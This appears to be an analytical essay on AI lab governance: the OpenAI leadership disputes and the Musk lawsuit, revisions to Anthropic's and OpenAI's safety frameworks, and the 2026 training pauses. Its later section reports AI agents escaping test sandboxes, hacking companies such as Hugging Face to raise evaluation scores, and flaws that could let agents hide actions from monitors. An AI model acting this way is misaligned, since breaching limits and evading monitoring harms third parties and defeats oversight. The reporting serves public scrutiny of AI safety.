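Amodei also seems to have wanted more authority. Sutskever wrote in 2023 that Amodei had sought to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he did not know Amodei's exact conditions, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. This account does not refute Amodei's, because a researcher who thinks his colleagues are careless may want to run their department for that reason. But it does mean that Amodei's dispute with Altman was about who should be in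 charge as well as about the charter.

### Did the splits reduce the danger?

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and soon co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company announced that it would sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence, so that short-term commercial pressure could not distort its work. In his deposition, Sutskever said that he had "a big new vision" and that a new company suited it better, although the company's name sounds like a criticism of OpenAI.

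Critics of the argument that careful people should build AI object that each split added a competitor. More competitors may leave each company less time to be careful. Musk founded another competitor, xAI, in 2023. By May 2026, Musk's company, OpenAI and Anthropic were all preparing to sell shares to the public, and Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, expected the three sales to be among the largest ever.

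The objection depends on how much risk competition adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leading company working alone would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a more careful rival would have a 5% chance and be equally likely to finish first. Founding the rival would then lower the overall risk to 7.5%. But if competition makes both companies hurry, and that adds three percentage points to the risk from each, the overall risk is 10.5%, which is higher than if the rival had never been founded. In this example, founding the rival reduces the risk only if hurrying adds less than 2.5 points.

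Defenders of the new companies reply that the race would have happened anyway, because Meta and several Chinese companies also wanted to build powerful AI. In their view, Anthropic added little to the race and gave safety researchers a place to work on the most capable models. This claim can't be tested, but the defence is weaker for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off much of the commercial race.

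The remaining premise is that the careful people will stay careful and stay in charge. Sutskever no longer seems confident of that. He said in his deposition that whoever is in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at getting and using power, and that choosing among the candidates will be like choosing between politicians.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to change who controlled the technology without leaving Google. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. People familiar with the plans said the founders did not think a single corporation should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring, and DeepMind's managers told the staff.

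The founders reasoned much as Musk had, except that he had feared Hassabis and they feared the parent company. Their bargaining position was weak. They had great scientific prestige and could have resigned, but Google owned the laboratory, paid for its research and supplied its computers, and they had no vote to overrule it.

It is hard to say whether the founders cared more about their own freedom or about protecting the public, because independence would have increased both and the report relied on unnamed people. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit. He gained authority over far more of Google's AI but remained under the corporate control he had tried to loosen.

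### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

At OpenAI, the people with doubts about the chief executive had votes on the nonprofit board that controlled the company. A majority of the directors could dismiss him without asking the staff or Microsoft, by then the largest investor.

Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He said in his deposition that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left during 2023 for unrelated reasons, leaving Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever and the independent directors could now form a majority of four to two.

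OpenAI's independent directors asked Ilya Sutskever for evidence about Sam Altman's conduct, and he sent them a 52-page memo using a form of disappearing email. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had supplied most of the screenshots in it. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported his testimony that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying" and had set executives against one another. Sutskever added that such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe AGI.

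Sutskever's memo was mainly about Altman's honesty and management, but part of it concerned a safety procedure. Sutskever wrote that Altman had misled Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before an internal safety board. Under questioning in 2025, he conceded that he had heard this only from Murati. He did not know whether the model had gone before the board, and he realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman was for or against the review.

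On 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Toner later testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision was not a response to the company's safety practices. Emmett Shear, whom the board named interim chief executive on 19 November, also denied that a specific disagreement about safety was the reason.

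Many people nevertheless described the dismissal as a fight between caution and acceleration, and they had some grounds. Altman had written to staff in 2019 about rival "tribes" in the company. Sutskever led a team working on the dangers of superhuman AI, and in October Toner had published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. The directors said Altman had lacked candour but gave the public no examples, so other people supplied explanations. Accelerationists could present the affair as proof that people worried about AI would wreck a successful company, while those afraid of catastrophe could say it was when OpenAI lost its internal restraints. Both accounts left out the directors' complaint about candour.

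But candour and safety are hard to separate when a board depends on the chief executive for its information. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. If so, they could not have judged whether the company was being careful, even if they agreed with him about its pace. Altman rejects the charge of dishonesty and testified that he believes he is "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", Ortutay and O'Brien report.

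In the days after the dismissal, both sides appealed to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. The executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be contrary to the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. She was right in principle, since a company that exists to benefit humanity should close if it is doing harm. But she was speaking to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company, and she had not shown them the harm. Even Sutskever, who had voted with her, thought that destroying the company at that point would "definitely" not be consistent with the mission.

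OpenAI's directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. The merger would have reunited the factions that split in 2021, with the one that left in charge. Sutskever did not know which company had approached the other. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive director, that he himself was "very unhappy" about the idea, and that the talks were extremely brief. He said Anthropic raised practical obstacles, but according to press reports at the time, Amodei turned the board down.

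Altman's supporters had more to offer the staff. Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team and would take their colleagues too. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. On 20 November, 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned.

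Such a lopsided letter shows how much power the staff had when they acted together, but it is weak evidence of their reasons. Employees would have signed it whether they admired Altman, wanted to sell shares, or feared being left behind if their colleagues quit. Toner later said that many also feared retaliation. Sutskever himself signed, and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. In his deposition, he denied having worried about his own shares.

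Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and all but one of the directors who had voted against him left the board. He agreed to an investigation, and the new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. In March 2024 the directors announced that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. According to the New Yorker, the firm never produced a written report, so outsiders cannot see which of the memo's claims it examined.

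### What the Musk trial settled

Most of the sworn evidence about these events exists because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the founding mission to enrich themselves, and accused the company of putting profit before safety. He asked the court to remove both men, unwind the for-profit structure and order OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion to the nonprofit.

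Musk asked for the money to go to the charity and not to himself, which is some evidence that he meant what he said. But the remedy would also have crippled OpenAI, a competitor of his company xAI, and OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt to sabotage a rival. Altman testified that Musk's plans had earlier alarmed his co-founders. When they asked what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, Altman said, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children.

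The trial in Oakland ended on 18 May 2026 without a decision on the main charge. After deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its obligations also failed, according to Fortune (2026).

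The jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before the cut-off dates, which were in August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that they therefore never had to decide whether the founders had misused his donations or broken promises to him. Musk said he would appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

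No court has therefore ruled on whether Altman lied to his board or neglected safety. The testimony still has value, because lawyers for the other side could challenge it and because some of it went against the witness's interest. Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion when he testified, so he had reason not to damage the company, but he now runs a competitor. The memos and notes that he and Amodei wrote at OpenAI are better evidence in this respect, because they date from before either man had a rival company. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described those papers as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". However, Sutskever and Amodei had each been in conflict with Altman.

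### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, to be led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to find, within four years, ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that July, to use over those four years.

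The promise was smaller than it sounded, because the amount of computing power was fixed while the company grew. If OpenAI used ten times as much computing power over the four years as it had secured in July 2023, the team would get 2% of the total. Even so, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the promise and that the lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

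Leike resigned in May 2024, in the same week as Sutskever, and wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", that his team had been "sailing against the wind", and that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Five people familiar with the team's work supported his account and said the problem had become worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman.

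OpenAI dissolved the team that month and said it would spread the work across its research groups. Altman replied that Leike was right, the company had a lot more to do, and it was committed to doing it. Brockman then published a longer statement in which he and Altman listed the company's work on safe deployment and said there was no proven playbook for the path to AGI. They did not explain what had happened to the 20%.

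The timing has at least two plausible explanations. One is that Sutskever had lost his board seat and most of his influence, so Altman no longer needed to offer computing power in return for his support. Another is that ChatGPT was growing quickly and chips were scarce, and other research teams may have gone short too. But the fixed promise was meant to protect the team from that competition, so general scarcity doesn't justify breaking it.

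OpenAI's stated reason for spreading safety work across teams could also be sincere. Safety researchers who work alongside product teams may catch problems that a separate department would miss. But under this arrangement nobody has a budget reserved for long-term safety, so outsiders can no longer ask whether the company has spent it.

### Where power inside a company comes from

The OpenAI board's 2023 vote to dismiss Sam Altman was legally valid, but the dismissal lasted only five days. Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote about management in the 1930s, held that good executives do not issue orders that people cannot or will not obey. Gibbons quotes him to challenge economists' habit of assuming that employees simply follow the boss's decisions. OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the 745 employees who threatened to leave stay, and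 the company was worth little without them.

A threat to leave works best when many people make it together and have somewhere to go. OpenAI's staff could make a believable threat because Microsoft offered them jobs and the computers they would need. Safety researchers have usually left alone or in small groups, after losing the argument. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning. Departures like his give critics a new platform but leave fewer of them inside the company to object to later decisions.

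Employees who held shares in OpenAI had a reason to defend its value, and for a time the company could also use those shares to discourage former employees from criticising it. In May 2024 it became public that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. A researcher with a safety complaint might therefore have had to choose between making it public and keeping most of his savings. Altman said he had not known about the provision, though some critics did not believe him, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce it.

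An executive who controls the computers can stop a project without rejecting it. If a safety team's request for chips keeps being delayed, the team has no decision to appeal, and it may take months to be sure that the delay is deliberate. DeepMind's founders faced a larger version of this problem, since even a legally independent DeepMind would probably have had to keep renting its computers from Google.

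Access to information may matter most, because it determines how well people can use the other powers. The directors who dismissed Altman worked part-time and depended on insiders to tell them what was happening. Sutskever said he had not checked Murati's claims with the other people they concerned and did not recall the directors discussing whether to interview them. He later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The board made Murati interim chief executive on Friday, but by Sunday she was working to bring Altman back, so the directors lost the support of the person who had supplied most of their evidence.

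## When do companies keep safety promises that cost them something?

OpenAI could quietly break its promise to the Superalignment team because outsiders could not see how it allocated its computing power. A safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, makes such a retreat harder to hide. The developer writes it before knowing which model will have those capabilities or how much that model could earn. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

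### Four steps with room for judgement

Suppose a developer worries that its chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. It sets a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help to a person with basic training in biology, and tests each new model against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must add safeguards, such as classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers) and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Someone then decides whether the safeguards are good enough to proceed with training or release.

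Even a carefully written threshold can be ambiguous. In February 2026 Anthropic set one at the point where AI could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April Anthropic chose the meaning based on capabilities and said the change was not significant. But that version is probably harder to meet, because progress also depends on computing power, so researchers who work twice as fast may not produce twice the progress.

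Evaluations leave more room for judgement. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests for biological risk. Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end.

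A developer can also change the safeguard. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, ASL-3, to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It called this a minor revision. The requirement became easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect.

The company itself decides whether to keep a safety promise. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose its directors, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers, but neither power lets the trust stop a training run.

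### Anthropic's promise to pause

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government in 2023, Anthropic described "our commitment to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" as perhaps the most notable feature of its scaling policy. The commitment applied whenever the company's ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Later versions of the policy changed this commitment.

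| Version | What Anthropic committed to |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pausing training or delaying release if safety procedures fall behind |
| 2.0, October 2024 | If ASL-3 safeguards are not ready, acting promptly to bring the risk down to acceptable levels in the meantime |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Not training or releasing models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Some safeguards whatever rivals do, and stricter ones as recommendations for the whole industry, with no promise to pause |
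| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that the company remains free to pause when it thinks fit |

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite in version 3.0: ambiguous evaluations had made it hard to persuade others to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the company could not meet the requirements at the highest levels on its own. On the last point, the research organisation RAND had judged that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". In a statement that Firstpost quotes, the company also cited "heightened competition".

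Anthropic now holds that some of its old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, because a careful company that paused alone would fall behind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. GovAI also points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw a broken promise, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but some critics say its employees had told them to treat the pause as binding.

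The critics have a good argument about competition. Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is useful mainly because competition makes pausing difficult. If a company drops the promise when competition gets fiercer, the promise never restrained it much. In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change openly, before reaching the levels it thought it could not meet. It says it could instead have defined those levels to be easy to meet, which would have been harder for outsiders to notice.

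### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

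The reasoning is that OpenAI's restraint protects the public less once another company is selling a model that poses the same danger. But the conditions are weaker than they look. If a rival's unguarded model can already help someone build a weapon, a second such model adds less danger than the first did, so a more reckless rival makes it easier for OpenAI to find that an adjustment adds little risk. The least careful company in the industry also sets the minimum for the fourth condition.

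Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's analysis, made the more basic objection that OpenAI had not stated how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked, and had not yet worked out what it would do about "Critical" capabilities, its highest category. The critic concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment.

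Each company also keeps a second document, alongside its voluntary one, to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers duties such as those under the European Union's AI Act, and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers California's SB 53. OpenAI says its framework may go further than the law requires. A company that puts its most demanding promises in the voluntary document can still withdraw them without asking a regulator.

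### A threshold that Anthropic said it had met

In November 2026, shortly before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. According to a document dated 9 November, its newest released model had probably not met the threshold by itself.

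The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. This is reasonable, since benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for proof may act too late.

The earlier measurements show how close a company can come to a threshold without crossing it. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had seen an unredacted version of the report, calculated from the company's figures that the factor was 1.97. At that rate, a year of work falls short of the twofold threshold by about eleven days of ordinary progress.

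METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess in October was that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. Its range for the speed-up is too wide for any evaluator to have distinguished 1.97 from 2.

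Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate safety reason, and the redactions also protect trade secrets.

Anthropic's current policy did not require it to stop when it met the threshold. Instead, the company plans to keep central records of its critical development work, search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and pursue ambitious security research. Its March 2025 policy treated dramatic acceleration of AI development as a reason for safeguards beyond ASL-3, and the company still promised then not to train without adequate safeguards. The old threshold concerned what a single model could do,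 so Anthropic might not have crossed it. But the episode came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it was close to the situation for which the company had written that promise.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work during 2026 to their own disadvantage, mainly because of an attack that neither had planned for. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, trying to raise their scores. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Altman said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*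 (2026).

| Decision | Trigger | What the company stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | The Hugging Face breach | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced on 31 August | Break-ins by its own models during tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and external cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the training |
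| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, reported on 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | The October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, 30 November | No incident, by its own account | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success, which can teach the model to use forbidden shortcuts. *Path to Astra*, a company account published in September, details OpenAI's August pause. Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 test runs after the Hugging Face disclosure and found that its models had broken into three organisations. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then became the second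 leading developer to reveal a pause. Anthropic's pause excluded training it considered less risky, and OpenAI's September pause applied only to its most capable models.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, during which it had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found unknown flaws that let them "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet", according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted both activities on 1 October, with no internet access during training, but did not announce this until 23 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the original escape to 2 September, but an 11-day pause ending on 1 October must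 have begun on about 20 September, the date OpenAI gave at the time.

Outside evaluators could not confirm that OpenAI's systems were secure. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

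Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's November delay of its next model, and that he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The repairs are reassuring, but it is worrying that the systems had so many issues to fix.

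### What forced these decisions?

In three of the five cases, the company paused work after an incident. Those pauses are weaker evidence of sincerity than their cost suggests, because even a company that cared only about money would have wanted to avoid a second break-in and the lawsuits that might follow. They are better evidence that a visible failure can lead a company to stop work it had continued despite a written warning.

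Staff mattered most in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the release because its researchers raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Researchers have unusual influence just before a release, because managers who overrule them would have to explain themselves if the model later attacked someone. More than a thousand employees across the industry had also recently signed a public warning.

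The influence of customers and regulators on these decisions is harder to trace. The companies cited incidents and their own standards as reasons, although organisations that buy AI agents care whether those agents attack other firms. The US government did intervene over a different problem in June, when a technique for bypassing the controls on Anthropic's model Fable 5 appeared online. Anthropic judged that the technique exposed only minor, known flaws, but it sent senior staff to negotiate with the Commerce Department, The Next Web reported.

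The timing of Anthropic's November delay is consistent with more than one explanation. The delay came 20 days after the company said it had met its research threshold, so the framework may have strengthened the internal argument for caution. It also came 11 days after trading in Anthropic's shares began. The share sale had already raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so the announcement could no longer reduce the proceeds. Neither fact proves a motive. The policy did not require the delay, and Amodei presented it as a choice.

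### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support international work on the technical methods and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask for a pause, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the aim as being able to slow down if that ever becomes necessary.

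The open letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He called it the most important open letter in years, partly because so many people inside the industry were willing to sign.

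The November 2023 letter brought Altman back because 745 people threatened to leave. "Pacing the Frontier" addressed its demand to the government and included no threat. The signatories' employers could endorse it without changing their schedules, so the endorsements are weak evidence of what either company would give up.

The companies may still have been sincere. Axios compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would be better off if both held back, but each does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does. A company in that position can want an enforceable slowdown for everyone and still refuse to slow down alone. Anthropic gave the same reason for abandoning its promise to pause.

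Management's endorsement may, however, have co-opted the staff. Employees who had signed to put pressure on management found that management had signed too, which left less to argue about inside the company. But the letter also gave employees a public statement to quote the next time an executive wanted to hurry, and within seven weeks Amodei had published his call for a slower pace.

### Promises kept, rewritten and untested

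The promises that companies kept were mostly ones they could keep without giving up much. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place when it said it would, and later wrote that it had done so "at reasonable costs". It had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for each future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for the next such model in February 2026. It also set a goal of building an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as all participants in its public bug bounty combined. It met this goal in October, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, although the company itself judged whether it had succeeded.

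Both companies have only partly kept a newer promise, made in September, to give outside evaluators the employee-like access that Amodei had proposed. thezvi calls it an excellent commitment but says the evaluators have not received full access, because the companies also have intellectual property to hide.

Anthropic rewrote its most expensive promise, the pause, before having to carry it out. It also did not fully keep a smaller promise, made in 2023, to define the fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. It named some thresholds beyond ASL-3 in 2025, but in February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3 safeguards, it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

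The two companies' biggest sacrifices of 2026 belong in a separate category because neither company has described them as fulfilling an earlier promise to stop. People who distrust written commitments can point out that the companies stopped anyway when they had reason to, but people who want binding rules can reply that the companies decided for themselves what counted as a reason and when to start again.

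Several promises remain untested. OpenAI has promised to announce it publicly if it ever lowers its requirements because of a rival, but it is not known to have lowered them for that reason. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. The company must decide at about the same time whether to extend its delay. The largest promise, which has no date, is Amodei's: he wrote in November that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". thezvi found no explanation of how Amodei would discover this, and without a published threshold, outsiders could not tell whether he had broken his word.

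## Do companies use safety arguments to get the regulation they want?

AI developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks whenever their directors agree, but they can't do the same with laws, so they work hard to shape AI laws before they pass. Their opponents often call this regulatory capture. Some mean that a company asks for strict rules because its rivals can't afford to comply with them, while others mean the opposite, that it talks about safety to get weak rules or none.

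### How a company can gain from regulation

The classic theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Unlike a company, the state can compel people. An industry with political influence could use that power to get a subsidy, but a subsidy attracts new firms that will want a share, so the industry does better if the state keeps new firms out. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

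Industries also want rules against substitutes for their products. In the early 1930s American railways were losing freight to lorries. Texas and Louisiana set a load limit of 7,000 pounds for lorries that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for lorries that served only one. Fear of damage to the roads could justify a weight limit, but hardly one that depended on how many stations a lorry served.

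Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now associate him with it. His claims were also less sweeping than those of many who cite him. He thought politics gave small firms more influence than they would have in an open market. When the government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries a quota equal to 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. His theory therefore predicts exemptions for small firms as well as barriers against them.

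Later economists refined the idea. In 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy they called raising rivals' costs. A company may welcome an expense of its own if it hurts competitors more. Sam Peltzman, an economist in Stigler's tradition, accepted that some rules do good overall and still favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his examples: the tests American law requires for new drugs, which large firms can afford more easily than small innovators, and the banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks closed.

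Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in government, added the role of moral arguments in 1983. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the legal shops were closed. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it.

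The free-market R Street Institute has applied Yandle's idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. But opponents of AI rules form similar coalitions. Academics who want to study open models, whose weights anyone can download, oppose on principle some rules that would also cost Meta and its investors money. The law in Yandle's story may still have been a good one, and the bootleggers' profit is only a reason for politicians to check who wrote the details.

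### A $10 million rule

Suppose a law requires every company that trains AI models to spend $10 million a year on audits and paperwork, whatever its size.

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost if the law applies only above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Challenger | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Start-up | $20 million | 50% | Nothing |

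Without an exemption, the start-up would probably close. But Illinois's SB 315 applies only above $500 million, so the start-up would pay nothing under a similar law. The heaviest burden would then fall on the challenger, the company closest to competing seriously with the large developer.

Even without the exemption, the large developer may not gain. Suppose it wins all the start-up's customers and keeps 30% of the extra $20 million as profit. It earns $6 million and spends $10 million on compliance, so it loses $4 million. The developer benefits only if the rule removes several such rivals, or one that would have grown very large. In practice, part of the compliance cost would also rise with size, since a bigger company has more models to audit.

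The charge that a company backs strict regulation to shut out rivals can be partly checked. For it to hold, the rules must impose a fixed cost, their threshold must be low enough to cover those rivals, and the rivals must be worth removing.

### What researchers have found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, lobbying for a law that serves the public interest is not capture, even if the company profits. The paper draws on 17 interviews from early 2024 with experts in government, universities and civil society. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence companies had.

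Most of them feared rules that were too weak. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run already costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested the milder motive that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to catch up while it doesn't have to spend more.

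Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting more than any other channel of influence (15 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13) and influence over academics (10). These counts reflect what experts noticed and don't measure how well each channel works. Wei and colleagues chose not to interview anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so only outsiders describe the companies' motives.

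*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes one way a company could use safety to weaken a law. A developer publishes a safety framework and calls its tests rigorous, which suggests it can be trusted to govern itself. When legislators propose binding rules, the developer says the science of testing is too young to put into law. Governments and universities then help improve the science, often with industry money, which makes the voluntary system look more respectable. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters start a small, controlled fire so that a larger one has nothing to burn.

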